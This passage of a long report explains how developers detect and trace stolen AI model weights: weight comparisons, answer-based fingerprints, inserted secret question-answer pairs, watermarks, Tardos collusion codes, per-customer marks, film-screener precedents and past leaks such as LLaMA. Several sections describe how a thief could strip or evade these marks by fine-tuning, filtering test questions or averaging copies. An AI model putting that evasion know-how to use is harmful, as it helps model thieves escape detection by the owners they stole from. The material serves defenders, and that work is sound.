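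A thief who knows which fingerprint the owner uses could train his copy to suppress it. The SELF team tried this on Llama 2, and the distance stayed below 17 even when the model performed too badly to use. Thakur and Khoury's method did less well in a similar experiment on a small network. Reducing the score to the detection threshold lowered the network's performance by 1.5%, and pushing it reliably below the threshold lowered performance by 12%. Many thieves would accept a 1.5% loss, but 12% might be too much for someone whose stolen model is only a few months ahead of the best free one.

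Developers of a test can only try the disguises they have thought of. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers believed were robust, and they do not claim to catch someone who can afford extensive retraining. But a disguise can itself be evidence. If two models look unrelated weight by weight but have nearly identical singular values, someone has probably rearranged one of them, which an innocent developer would have little reason to do.

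### Distillation and the direction of copying

A model trained from scratch on another model's answers inherits none of its weights. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, models distilled this way scored 0.002 with their teachers, no higher than unrelated models did. Zhu and colleagues count them as independent by definition. SELF did match three models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had made by distillation, but it matched them to the Qwen and Llama models DeepSeek had started from, not to the teacher. Comparisons of activity might pick up some resemblance to a teacher but would have trouble distinguishing it from the resemblance between unrelated models.

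Weight tests therefore don't help against distillation, but they can distinguish it from theft. If a company admits training on a rival's answers but denies taking the weights, a weight test could show whether it took them.

A match on these tests means that two models have a common ancestor, but it doesn't show who copied whom, because the score is the same in both directions. To prove that its model came first, the owner would need dated training records or earlier versions of the model.

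### The investigator needs the suspect's weights

All these methods are white-box tests, which need access to the internals of the suspect model. An ideological leaker provides this by publishing the file. If a competitor sells a renamed copy, a court might order it to let an independent expert examine the weights, and the SELF test is designed for that situation. An intelligence service, or a company that runs a stolen model only for its own staff, will not volunteer the file. To get a court order, the owner first needs some other reason for suspicion, such as the way the model answers questions.

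## Recognising a copy from its answers

A developer that suspects a chatbot of running its stolen model can usually only send it questions and read the answers, like any other customer. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes this black-box situation as one in which the owner has no access to the chatbot's weights, internal activity or training records.

The thief controls everything between the question and the answer. He can change the answers by fine-tuning the model, giving it hidden instructions such as "You are Max, a cheerful banking assistant", or having it look things up before it replies. Even an unchanged copy rarely gives the same long answer twice, because a language model normally picks each word fragment partly at random, weighted by the probabilities it calculates.

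The fingerprint in a model's answers can be natural, such as a habit picked up in training, or inserted by the owner, who might train the model to give a particular reply to a secret question.

### Habits the model already has

The simplest approach is to put the same questions to both models and compare the answers. LLMmap and SEF use neural networks to turn the answers into lists of numbers, then measure how close the lists are. MET runs a statistical test of whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. TRAP instead uses a request for a random number with a string of nonsense characters added. The characters are chosen by trial and error so that the owner's model replies with a particular number, such as 314. A copy should also reply 314, while an unrelated model will probably give another number.

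In *SoK*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared these four methods with tests that need the suspect's internals. They assembled 149 versions of seven open-weight models with 1.1 to 14 billion weights. The versions differed in 13 common ways, including fine-tuning, compression, merging and hidden instructions. The table includes HuRef and REEF, described earlier, and PDF, which compares how widely the weights vary from layer to layer. AUC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen copy a higher score than a randomly chosen unrelated model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

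| Method | What the investigator needs | AUC | Copies recognised at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Weights | 0.995 | 99% |
| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 94% |
| REEF | Internal activity | 0.896 | 63% |
| TRAP | Answers | 0.712 | 23% |
| MET | Answers | 0.654 | 36% |
| LLMmap | Answers | 0.632 | 25% |
| SEF | Answers | 0.581 | 28% |

MET gave the right verdict on 89% of the pairs, compared with 36%. If the seven families were about equally large, though, no more than one pair in seven was a true copy, so a test that always returned "unrelated" would have been right at least 86% of the time.

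Fine-tuning made copies hardest to recognise. MET's AUC for fine-tuned copies was 0.505. The answer-based methods also did worse when the original was a base model, trained only to continue text, than when it was trained to follow instructions. For one Qwen model, MET's AUC was 0.44 for the base version and 0.81 for the instruction-trained version. Shao and colleagues suggest that base models' answers are more varied and so less recognisable. They consider the answer-based methods too unreliable for practical use.

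#### Comparing probabilities instead of words

*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that does much better. It relies on the probabilities behind a model's answers, which are fairly stable even though the answers vary from one attempt to the next. The owner can't see the suspect model's probabilities, but it can calculate its own model's probabilities for the suspect's text.

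Suppose the suspect model writes a paragraph about bridges. The owner calculates the probability that its own model would write each fragment of that paragraph, then does the same for three public models. A small neural network condenses the four rows of probabilities into a short list of numbers. The suspect model counts as a copy if its list is close to the list for the owner's model and further from the lists for the public models.

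At a 3% false positive rate, this method recognised 87–100% of the copies of five models. The tests that need access to the suspect model's internals mostly recognised about 90%. For a sixth model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, Yang and colleagues' method recognised only 54% of the copies, while TRAP recognised 74%. They don't give a way to predict which models will be difficult, so an owner would have to test the method on altered copies of its own model before relying on it.

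#### Suspects the test has not met before

Some methods identify a service by comparing it with a catalogue of known ones. *FLIPS* (2026) reports 77% accuracy in telling apart 237 set-ups of 25 models with 32 questions each. A regulator could use this to check whether a service still runs the model it declared. However, a thief's altered copy wouldn't be in the catalogue, and the method was only a little over twice as good as chance at spotting set-ups that were missing from it. The method also assumes the service isn't trying to deceive anyone.

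A test can also look better on the models its developers used to design it than on new ones. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a test based on the number of word fragments that a service reports for each request. The test was perfect during development. When it was tried on new pairs of services, it couldn't assess half of them because services limited requests or left out the counts. Of the related pairs it could assess, it recognised only half.

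### One secret pair, from insertion to verdict

Before a theft, an owner can give its model a response pattern that no other model is likely to have. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) did this with the same 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*.

For each question, a language model was given a common English word and wrote a sentence beginning with it. One question starts "Documentation is a crucial part of any project" and breaks off after "often overlooked until the". It looks like something a customer might type. Earlier methods often used strings of random words, which a thief could easily filter out.

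To choose the answer, they had Llama calculate the probability of every possible next fragment. Suppose "end" has 60%, "last" 25%, "final" 4%, "very" 3% and "project" 2%. They excluded the most likely fragments that together reach 80%, here "end" and "last", and picked one of the next three at random, in this case "final". The answer is sensible but uncommon. On average, the unmarked model gave the chosen answers a probability of 1.4%. Training a model to give completely random answers to ordinary questions would have distorted it much more.

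Next, they fine-tuned the model until "final" became its most likely continuation. To limit damage to its other abilities, they mixed in ordinary text from the original model and repeatedly moved the weights partway back to their original values.

Suppose a thief takes the marked model, fine-tunes it and sells access. The owner's staff open an account, send the unfinished sentence and check whether the reply begins with "final". A single reply is weak evidence either way, because an unrelated model will sometimes continue the sentence that way, and fine-tuning may have erased this pair from a stolen copy. The owner therefore sends many secret questions and counts the matches.

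Because the owner picks each answer at random from three candidates and keeps the choice secret, an unrelated model can't be expected to match more than a third of them. If the owner sends M questions and requires m matches, with m above M/3, the false positive rate is at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/3)²).

With 200 questions and 100 required matches, the upper limit on the chance of wrongly flagging an unrelated model is about 1 in 67,000. With ten questions and five required matches, the limit is 57%, too high to be a useful guarantee. The true rate is usually far lower, because unrelated models rarely give any of the three candidate answers. Nasery and colleagues tested their question-answer pairs on 14 unmarked public models and found that even ten questions separated marked from unmarked models well.

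### Why an owner needs thousands of pairs

Nasery and colleagues inserted 24,576 pairs into Llama, and its scores on six standard tests of ability fell only slightly. They say this is about a hundred times as many pairs as earlier methods could insert.

The researchers tested how many pairs would survive ordinary changes by fine-tuning marked models on a public set of instructions. More than 60% of 8,192 pairs survived, but the researchers did not report survival for the full 24,576. Of 1,024 pairs, 77% survived with the measures that protect the model's abilities and 97% survived without them, so an owner has to trade durability against quality. When a marked model was merged in equal parts with an unmarked one, 61% of 1,024 pairs survived. Hidden instructions reduced recognition from 99% to 55%, but training the model with such instructions beforehand restored it to almost 99%.

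If 60% of the pairs survive, 200 questions should produce about 120 matches, comfortably above the 100 required in the example. The owner could recognise the fine-tuned copy with a small fraction of its pairs, but it needs the rest because each test may reveal the questions used. A thief who keeps records of his customers' questions can block those questions once he learns they were a test, and can warn other people who run copies. Nasery and colleagues assume that, in the worst case, each pair works only once. At 200 questions a test, 8,192 pairs are enough for 40 tests and 24,576 for 122. An owner with 300 pairs could run only one. An owner that marks each copy differently needs even more pairs.

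### Marks that are harder to erase

Xiong, Wu and colleagues point out in *iSeal* that an owner who sues may have to show the court, and therefore the thief, at least one question and its answer. A thief who had never noticed that pair could then train his copy to forget it, and share the pair with others who want to do the same.

Their method replaces separate pairs with a general rule. A small program uses a secret key to scramble ordinary text into apparent gibberish, and the owner trains the model to recover the original. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys. In court, the judge scrambles a text, sends the result to the suspect service and measures how closely the reply resembles the original. Forgetting one text doesn't remove the rule. The method also includes an error-correcting code, like those that make scratched CDs playable, so small changes to the reply don't prevent a match.

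Xiong and colleagues report 100% success on 12 models with up to 13 billion weights, against more than ten kinds of attack, some of which cut the success rate of earlier methods to 0%. The mark lowered the larger Llama 2 model's score on a set of language tests by only one percentage point, but it lowered Mistral 7B's by nine. The gibberish could also be a weakness, since a service that refused strange questions might never answer the judge.

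#### Invented families

In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) avoid strange questions by teaching the model facts that exist nowhere else. They invented two related families with six members, gave each person a job, a character and tastes, and trained the model on more than 300 short stories about them. To test a suspect, the owner sends the first half of a story and compares the reply with the real second half. The owner also does this with stories that were not used for training.

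KinGuard's score is the chance that a reply to a secret story matches better than a reply to an ordinary one. The score was 100% for all three marked models and 55% for an unmarked one. After fine-tuning, it ranged from 62% to 100%, depending on the model and the data. In the same tests, two earlier methods based on secret pairs usually fell to 0%.

KinGuard's lowest score, 62%, is less impressive than it looks, because a model that had never seen the stories scored 55%. The other methods' scores are the share of secret questions that still worked, so their baseline is 0%. ProFLingo, which searches for odd habits much as TRAP does, arguably did better than KinGuard on Llama 2, where 74–100% of its questions still worked.

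#### A slight preference for certain words

A mark can also be a statistical tendency spread over many answers. In the usual scheme, a secret key assigns a quarter of the vocabulary to a "green" list, which changes with the preceding word. The owner trains the model to favour green words only when it answers one kind of question, such as those in French. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that this mark survived fine-tuning, hidden instructions and rewording of the answers in all three models tested, while earlier secret pairs often stopped working.

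Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026) repeated part of that work in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* and found that the mark did more harm than the original tests had shown. The model's accuracy on a set of French tests fell only from 64% to 61%, but its French stories got so much worse that French-speaking customers would have noticed. The stories' perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, rose from 4.63 to 28.27, and their score from an AI judge fell from 7.76 to 3.73. Weakening the mark improved the writing, but the weakest version was no longer reliably detectable.

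Hwang and colleagues point out that an owner can look for the mark across many answers combined. Suppose an unmarked model uses green words 25% of the time and a weakly marked one 30%. A 200-word answer from the marked model should then contain about 60 green words instead of 50, which is only 1.6 standard deviations above chance. Twenty such answers should contain about 1,200 instead of 1,000, which is 7.3 standard deviations above chance. The owner can therefore use a weak mark, favouring a green word only where the model already rates it almost as likely as its first choice. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, this gave better writing for the same chance of detection.

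Other recent work has also moved away from memorised pairs. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), for example, describes a mark in how a model organises its conclusions on one subject. The owner measures this mark over many natural questions.

### A thief who expects the test

Most of these experiments made changes to the model that developers make every day. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) considered a thief who controls the service and knows how the published methods work, but doesn't know the owner's secrets. They tested ten methods on models with about 1 and 8 billion weights. For nine of the methods, the thief could stop 94–100% of the secret questions from producing a recognisable answer while keeping the service almost as useful to ordinary customers. Several of the same researchers had developed one of the nine, the method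 that fitted 24,576 pairs into Llama.

The tenth method, which used a green list, failed on 65% of the questions. The owner might still recognise the copy, because about a third of the answers would carry a mark that unrelated models rarely produce by chance. iSeal and KinGuard were not among the ten, so the evidence that they resist this kind of thief comes mainly from their developers' own tests.

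Shao and colleagues observe that the evasion attacks published so far don't combine a high success rate with fast answers, and a slow service is harder to sell. Some thieves may not try to evade detection, or may not know that the model contains a mark. Because evasion is still possible, a negative result from a black-box test is weak evidence of innocence, but a clear positive is strong evidence that the suspect's answers depend on the owner's model.

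A service that uses several models can hide a copy unintentionally. If it sends one question in five to the stolen model, and 60% of the secret pairs have survived, only 12% of the secret questions will produce a match. That is 24 matches out of 200, far below the 100 required earlier, but many more than the three or so expected from an unmarked model with a 1.4% chance of matching on each question.

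### Searching 100,000 services for one copy

Nearly all of this research assumes that the owner already has a suspect. Shao and colleagues do not study how to find suspects, but they mention clues such as similar performance or a similar number of weights. An owner without such clues might consider testing every AI service it can find.

Suppose one of 100,000 services runs the stolen model, and a test wrongly flags 0.01% of the others, or about ten. If the test also flags the true copy, the owner has 11 flagged services, each with a 1 in 11 chance of being the copy. A test with a 1% false positive rate, the level at which MET recognised 36% of copies, would produce about 1,000 false alarms and would probably miss the copy.

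A second, independent test of the flagged services, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of flagging any of the ten innocent ones again. The table gives the chance that a service flagged by every test is the stolen copy, assuming that the tests always flag the stolen copy.

| Number of independent tests | 1% false positive rate each | 0.01% false positive rate each |
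|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 2 | 9% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 91% | Almost 100% |

Repeating the test also makes a true copy more likely to be missed if every test has to flag it. Three independent tests that each recognise 36% of copies would all flag the stolen one less than 5% of the time, compared with 86% for tests that each recognise 95%.

The tests also have to be independent, and asking new questions of the same kind may not be enough. If two developers trained on similar data, their models may have similar habits, and a second habit test will find the same resemblance. Suppose one of the ten innocent services resembles the owner's model in this way. Repeating the test will still leave two services, each with a 50% chance of being the copy. Secret pairs come closer to independence because the owner chose each answer at random.

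However, the owner can't send secret questions to 100,000 services without showing them to every operator, including the thief. It would do better to search with ordinary questions and use the secret ones only on the few services that remain. Good reasons for suspicion help even more. If they narrow the list to 20 services before testing, one of which runs the copy, a service flagged by a single test with a 0.01% false positive rate has a 99.8% chance of being the right one.

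### Matches without theft

A service can give the secret answers without having the weights, by forwarding its customers' questions to the developer's own paid service and passing on the replies. The developer can check for this in its records. If a secret question reaches the paid service a second after the developer's staff sent it to the suspect, the suspect is a reseller.

Distillation is harder to rule out, because the new model may reproduce some of the original's patterns. Watermarks can also pass to the new model through distillation, according to earlier research that Nasery, Hayase and colleagues cite. Secret pairs are better evidence of theft, since someone who collects millions of answers for training is unlikely to have asked many of the secret questions. A court that saw such a match could then order a test of the weights to settle the question.

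### False claims of ownership

A dishonest developer could use the same tests to claim a model it didn't make. It could send 200 ordinary questions to a rival's service, record the replies and present them in court as secret pairs from its own model. The rival's model would match almost all of them. Xiong and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a service can also find some of its model's natural habits and claim them as a fingerprint.

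The owner can prevent this suspicion by registering its pairs before any dispute, because pairs registered before a rival's model exists can't have been chosen to fit it. The owner could deposit the list with someone both sides trust, or deposit only a hash of the list, which keeps the questions secret but would reveal any later change.

Another protection is to calculate each answer from the question and a secret key, instead of letting the owner choose it. Nasery and colleagues suggest this for their pairs, following an earlier method called Chain & Hash. A forger would then have to find a key that happens to produce the rival's answers. With 1,000 questions, three candidates for each answer and 500 required matches, each key he tries has less than a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of working, according to the formula given earlier. But he could still try many questions and keep only those whose calculated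 answers match the rival's, so someone else has to choose the questions.

In iSeal, a registration authority chooses both the key and the texts. Only the judge may run the test, and he uses a different text if the same owner later accuses someone else. This works only if the authority and the judge are honest, which Xiong and colleagues assume.

Registration can also help show who copied whom, which a match between weights can't do. A thief might register his own mark and add it to the stolen model. His copy would then contain both marks, while the original would contain only the owner's. But this works only if the owner marked and registered the model before the theft, because a mark added afterwards won't be in the thief's copy.

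## Marking each copy so that a leak points to its source

To learn which server or customer a leaked file came from, a model's owner has to put a different mark in each copy beforehand. Film studios have done this for more than twenty years with screeners, the preview copies they send to awards voters.

### Preview copies of films

The comedy *Something's Gotta Give* had appeared on the internet by January 2004. The Los Angeles Times' *Screener Ends Up on the Internet* reported that the copy had visible and hidden markings from a videocassette sent to Carmine Caridi, an actor and member of the Academy that awards the Oscars. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chicago Man Arrested for Criminal Copyright Infringement* (2004) explains that each tape had its own digital watermark, which investigators could match to the tape's recipient. The FBI examined seven nominated films from the internet,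 and the marks in all seven led to Caridi.

Caridi admitted passing tapes to Russell Sprague, who had received about 60 films a year from him for at least three years. FBI agents found copying equipment and hundreds of screeners at Sprague's home near Chicago. Sprague pleaded guilty to a copyright crime. The Academy's board voted unanimously to expel Caridi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Academy ousts actor involved in ‘screener’ flap*. Warner Bros. also won a court award against him. The watermark identified only Caridi, and the FBI had to investigate him to find Sprague.

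Marking may have reduced leaks, but this is harder to show. Andy Baio, a writer who has tracked piracy of Oscar nominees since 2004, found that 89% of nominees leaked as screeners in 2003 and 2004. Techdirt's *Analysis Of Pirated Oscar Movies Shows They're Almost All Available… In HD* puts his figure for 2015 at 33%, and by 2021 it was below 10%. In *Pirating the 2011 Oscars*, Baio wrote that watermarks and prosecutions had "almost certainly contributed" to the decline.

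However, 34 of the 36 films nominated in 2015 leaked in some form, mostly from other sources. TorrentFreak's *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed* attributes much of the later decline to streaming and earlier home releases, since pirates don't need a screener when they can copy a film from Netflix on the day it comes out. Studios changed both their release dates and their protection over the same years, so these figures don't show how much each change contributed to the decline.

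In 2008, the Digital Watermarking Alliance, an industry group with an interest in selling watermarks, commissioned a study of whether they deter piracy. *Forensics and Piracy Deterrence* reports that watermarks significantly reduced casual piracy but might not reduce piracy as a criminal enterprise. Someone who steals frontier weights is more like those criminals than like an actor who lends tapes to a friend.

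### When recipients compare their copies

Two people with differently marked copies can compare them. Wherever the files differ, they have found part of a mark and can change it. This is called collusion, and in the 1990s Dan Boneh and James Shaw developed codes that can survive it. They assumed that colluders can put whatever they like where their copies differ, but can't alter the mark where all their copies are the same, because they don't know it is there.

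*Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a small example of their code, for four recipients:

| Recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| B | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| C | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| D | 000 | 000 | 000 |

The owner hides the nine digits in the file in a secret order. Suppose A and C collude. They find the six digits of blocks 1 and 2, but A has a 1 and C has a 0 in all six places, so they can't tell which digits belong to which block. Only B's copy has different digits in the two blocks, so the owner will suspect B if the leaked file has 0s in block 1 and 1s in block 2.

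A and C could still frame B by luck. If they put three 1s and three 0s in the six places at random, there is a 1 in 20 chance that all three 1s land in block 2. If each block had 20 digits and they placed twenty 1s and twenty 0s, the chance would fall to about 1 in 138 billion. Boneh and Shaw proved that no binary code can guarantee catching a colluder without any risk of accusing an innocent person, so the owner has to choose how small the risk should be. The length of their code grew with the fourth power of the number of colluders, which *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (2010) describes as impractical.

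#### Why the length grows with the square

In 2003, Gábor Tardos described a much shorter code in *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes*. For each position, the owner picks a secret probability and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability. Suppose the probability at one position is 10%, and the leaked copy has a 1 there. Every recipient with a 1 at that position gains three points, and everyone else loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient can expect 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0 points. The colluders score higher on average, because the leaked digits came from their copies.

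After m positions, an innocent person's score has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √m. In a later version of the scoring, which also counts the 0s, the colluders together collect about 2m/π points. If there are c of them, each has 2m/(πc) on average. To stand out from the innocent scores, this has to be several times √m, so m has to grow with c². *The Blob* (2020) gives the resulting length as approximately

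m = (π²/2) × c² × ln(n/P),

where n is the number of recipients and P is the chance of accusing anyone falsely. Suppose a developer has marked copies on 1,000 servers and accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a false accusation. The logarithm is then about 20.7, and the mark needs the following number of digits:

| Copies the thief combines | Digits needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 410 |
| 5 | 2,560 |
| 10 | 10,200 |
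| 20 | 40,900 |

With five copies and 2,560 digits, a colluder scores on average about 6.4 standard deviations above an innocent recipient. Tardos's original formula, 100c² times the logarithm rounded up, would have needed 52,500 digits. *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* showed that codes about a fifth as long as Tardos's were typically enough, and later work shortened them further.

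Boneh and Shaw's assumption is less safe for weights than for films. A thief who fine-tunes a model changes nearly all its weights slightly, including those that were the same in every copy. If 30% of the digits that the colluders couldn't detect become unreadable as a result, the code has to be about twice as long (1/0.7² ≈ 2.04), or 5,200 digits for five copies. A model with a trillion weights has plenty of room for that, but the owner needs a way to write the digits so that most of them survive fine-tuning.

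### A record of time and place in one layer

Brown and colleagues describe such a method alongside their work on compressing stolen models. Their "forensic watermark" is a hidden mark in one copy's weights that records where and when that copy was held. The mark stores 128 bits, enough for a precise time and a server's ID number.

A BCH code, a standard type of error-correcting code, protects the record against errors. The record is first padded with zeros to 447 digits, and the code adds 64 check digits calculated from those 447. Another 129 zeros bring the total from 511 to 640 digits.

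They then randomly choose some of the weights in one layer. Each digit gets its own secret pattern of plus and minus signs, with one sign for each chosen weight. To write a 1, they add a tiny amount to the weights marked plus and subtract it from those marked minus. To write a 0, they do the opposite. They apply all 640 patterns to the same weights.

To read a digit, the owner multiplies each weight by its sign in that digit's pattern and adds up the results. The original weights and the other patterns are unrelated to these signs, so their contributions mostly cancel out. After scaling, the total is close to +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0. At the chosen mark strength, the random noise in this total is about one sixth, so a digit in an unaltered copy should be misread about once in a billion times.

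Fine-tuning could weaken the mark if it pushed the weights in the opposite direction. Brown and colleagues therefore calculate which way fine-tuning on a sample of ordinary text would push the weights, and remove the part of the mark that lies along that direction. Writing a mark takes 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, once the weights and sample data are in its memory. A developer could give a server's copy a new mark every hour with almost no computing time.

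#### How many errors the code can correct

Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a marked model on 1.2 million word fragments and recovered the whole record. They report that fewer than 3% of the digits were wrong before correction. But this code can correct only about seven errors in 511 digits, or 1.4%, because each correctable error uses nine of the 64 check digits. At an error rate of 3%, there would be about 15 errors, and correction would fail more than 98% of the time. There must have been seven or fewer errors, unless decoding also relied on knowing which digits were padding.

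The limit is easy to raise, because the zeros that pad the record take up space that could hold check digits. Another BCH code of the same length has room for a 130-digit record and corrects 55 errors, or almost 11%.

A stronger code would be useful because the fine-tuning test was mild. The lightest fine-tuning in the earlier comparison of Llama 2 copies used 370 million fragments, about 300 times as many as that test. The thief Brown and colleagues describe would also alter the weights far more. In their compression experiments, they reduced a model to about one bit per weight and then retrained it on a billion fragments to restore its abilities. They don't report whether the watermark survives this process.

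A rough calculation suggests that compression alone would not erase the mark. If the thief kept only the sign of each weight, the signal for each digit would fall from 6 standard deviations to about 4.8, and the owner would still misread fewer than one digit in a million. The effect of the retraining is harder to predict, because training on a billion fragments can change the weights a lot. *LineageMark* (2026) tested a different mark under milder compression. Four marks in a model with 1.3 billion weights survived compression to eight bits perfectly, but at four bits the owner could recover only a little over 90% of each. An error rate near 10% would be too high for Brown and colleagues' code, though the 55-error code could just correct it.

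#### Removing the mark on purpose

Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate removal of the marks. Adding random noise would work poorly for a thief who doesn't know the patterns. To cause errors in 3% of the digits, the noise would have to be about three times as large as the weights, which would ruin the layer. Training a replacement for the marked layer would be more promising, since a large model has dozens of other layers. The owner could respond by marking every layer.

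A thief with copies from two different servers could remove the marks much more easily. If both copies have marks in the same places, he can subtract one from the other to see which weights differ. He can also average them. Digits that are the same in both records survive, but the others cancel out, and the owner then reads them as 0 or 1 more or less at random. Two records in this code always differ in at least 15 of the 511 digits, and typically in far more, so the averaged copy would usually contain too many errors to match either server. An owner who expects this would do better to write a Tardos code into the weights in the same way.

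### A different mark for every customer

Some developers give customers the weights to run on their own computers, and these copies can leak. Mistral blamed one leak on an employee of an early customer. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a way to mark each customer's copy without training each one separately. The method works on models that contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each word fragment to a few of them. Earlier marks for these models, such as the one in *PathMark* (2026), identify the model's owner but not the customer who received the copy.

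Each customer's code has 16 positions with four possible symbols, which allows about 4.3 billion different codes. The developer trains one small set of weight changes for each symbol at each position, 64 in all. Each set changes which experts the router chooses when a secret string appears in a question. Training all 64 sets takes one to two hours for the two models that Liu and colleagues timed. To make a customer's copy, the developer adds the 16 sets for that customer's code, which takes a few seconds at most.

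With access to the weights, the owner can calculate how much of each set a leaked copy contains. This amount was almost exactly one for the sets that Liu and colleagues had added and zero for the rest. The method still recovered every code after they removed up to half of the experts in the marked layers. Reading the code from the router's choices was less reliable, with only 69–77% of the symbols correct after they removed a quarter of the experts. The marked models kept about 97% of their original accuracy on average, though one fell from 67.4% to 62.7% on mathematics problems.

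An owner can also read this mark from a chatbot's answers. In tests on five models with 7 to 31 billion weights, 128 questions were enough to recover the full code in 234 of 240 trials. But the secret strings look like "@@#!" or nonsense words, and a thief could set up his service to reject them. The fine-tuning tests were also short, with 300 steps of two texts each.

#### Averaging the customers' copies

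Liu and colleagues chose the codes at random, using Tardos's method, and then averaged the weights of several customers' copies. The table gives the largest group of customers for which they identified at least one member in every trial.

| Code | 100 customers | 1,000 customers | 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions, 4 symbols | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 positions, 4 symbols | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| 32 positions, 4 symbols | 100 | 20 | 8 |
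| 12 positions, 16 symbols | 100 | 64 | 20 |

The results for groups of 100 out of 100 customers mean little, because every customer is guilty. The result for groups of five among 10,000 is more surprising. Sixteen positions, equivalent to 32 binary digits, are enough to catch a member of the group, while the formula for Tardos codes would require about 2,800 digits at a one-in-a-million risk of false accusation.

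The difference arises because averaging preserves much more information than Boneh and Shaw's assumption guarantees. Suppose three colluders have the symbols 2, 2 and 3 at one position. Their averaged copy contains two thirds of the weight changes for symbol 2 and one third of those for symbol 3, and the owner can read these proportions. Combining the copies in another way might leave the owner less information. *BlackCATT* (2026) tested this with a different mark, for models trained jointly by several participants. A mark designed to withstand averaging also mostly withstood colluders who took each layer from a randomly chosen copy. Ordinary marks failed even against averaging.

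### Which copy leaked, and who took it

A mark that survives all this still identifies a copy, not a person. In December 2015, Quentin Tarantino's film *The Hateful Eight* appeared online before reaching cinemas. TorrentFreak's *FBI Investigates Hollywood Ties to Pirated 'Hateful Eight' Screener* reports that the watermark belonged to a disc intended for Andrew Kosove, the co-head of a production company. An office assistant had reportedly signed for the disc, but Kosove said he had never seen it. The mark could not show how the disc got from the company's office to Hive-CM8, the group that released the film (Fortune, 2015).

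The owner of a model can narrow the search by changing the marks often. If a server's copy keeps the same mark for a year, everyone with access during that year is a suspect, but if the mark changes every hour, the server's records for the hour it identifies might list only two or three people. If every layer carried a mark, a file stolen slowly would contain layers marked at different times, which would show how long the theft had lasted. None of this would help much if the thief used a colleague's password or altered the access records.

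The mark is also useless if the thief takes an unmarked copy. Liu and colleagues assume that the owner keeps the original weights secret and distributes only marked versions. A developer would also have to protect or mark its backups and the versions saved during training. Pirates similarly avoided marked screeners once they could get unmarked copies elsewhere.

An accused customer could object that the seller knows every customer's code and could have made the leaked copy itself. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* addresses this objection with a scheme in which the seller never learns the buyer's full code. A developer that marks the copies on its own servers has no separate buyer, but it could have an outside body keep the secret patterns so that no employee could use them to frame a colleague.

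The developer needs the leaked weights to read Brown and colleagues' watermark, as it does for other white-box tests. Besides court orders, Liu and colleagues mention buying a copy on the grey market as a way to get them. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2023) proposes putting one mark in a model's answers and another in its weights, so that the answers can provide enough evidence to get access to the weights.

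## What gave away the known leaks and copied models

Since 2022, several sets of model weights have leaked or appeared under another developer's name. In each case someone had posted the files online, so outsiders could examine them.

| Case | How it became public | What identified it | Time to identification | Who was named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model, 2022 | Torrent after a break-in | The people sharing it said what it was | At once | No public name |
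| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Torrent on 4chan | The poster said what it was | At once | A pseudonym |
| Mistral's "miqu", 2024 | Upload to Hugging Face | Its question format, then Mistral's chief executive | 3 days | A pseudonym |
| Llama3-V, 2024 | Release by its developers | Matching files and mistakes | 4 days | The developers, who had signed their work |
| Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, 2025 | Release by Huawei | Statistics of the weights | Accusation after 4 days, still disputed | Huawei |

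### Leaks of restricted weights

In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small American company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures. Strangers were soon sharing the weights of its image model over BitTorrent. They advertised the model as NovelAI's, so nobody had to work out where it came from. GitHub, a code-sharing website, published a takedown notice from NovelAI dated 30 November, nearly eight weeks after the break-in (GitHub, 2022). GitHub contacted the owners of the affected repositories and gave them a chance to make changes before it disabled anything.

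Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023. CyberScoop reported that Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, a torrent of the weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The poster used the pseudonym "llamanon", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023). Someone also asked Meta to add the torrent link to its GitHub page.

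Meta therefore didn't have to do any work to detect and identify the copy. Tracing its source was harder. Unless Meta had marked each copy differently, the source could have been any approved researcher or anyone who had got into a researcher's account.

Meta tried to limit the damage with takedown requests. On 20 March, about two and a half weeks after the leak, it asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the weights. Other users had already copied the repository. Meta (2023) alleged that all or most of these copies infringed to the same extent as the original, so GitHub acted against the whole network of 403 repositories. This did not affect the torrent, because its users get the files from one another.

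Leaks of much smaller files have also been hard to contain with takedowns. The Decoder reported that in 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, and users copied it more than 8,000 times on GitHub despite mass takedowns. That leak contained no model weights. The leaked LLaMA probably lost value because Meta released a better model, Llama 2, in July 2023 and let anyone download it.

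#### The model called miqu

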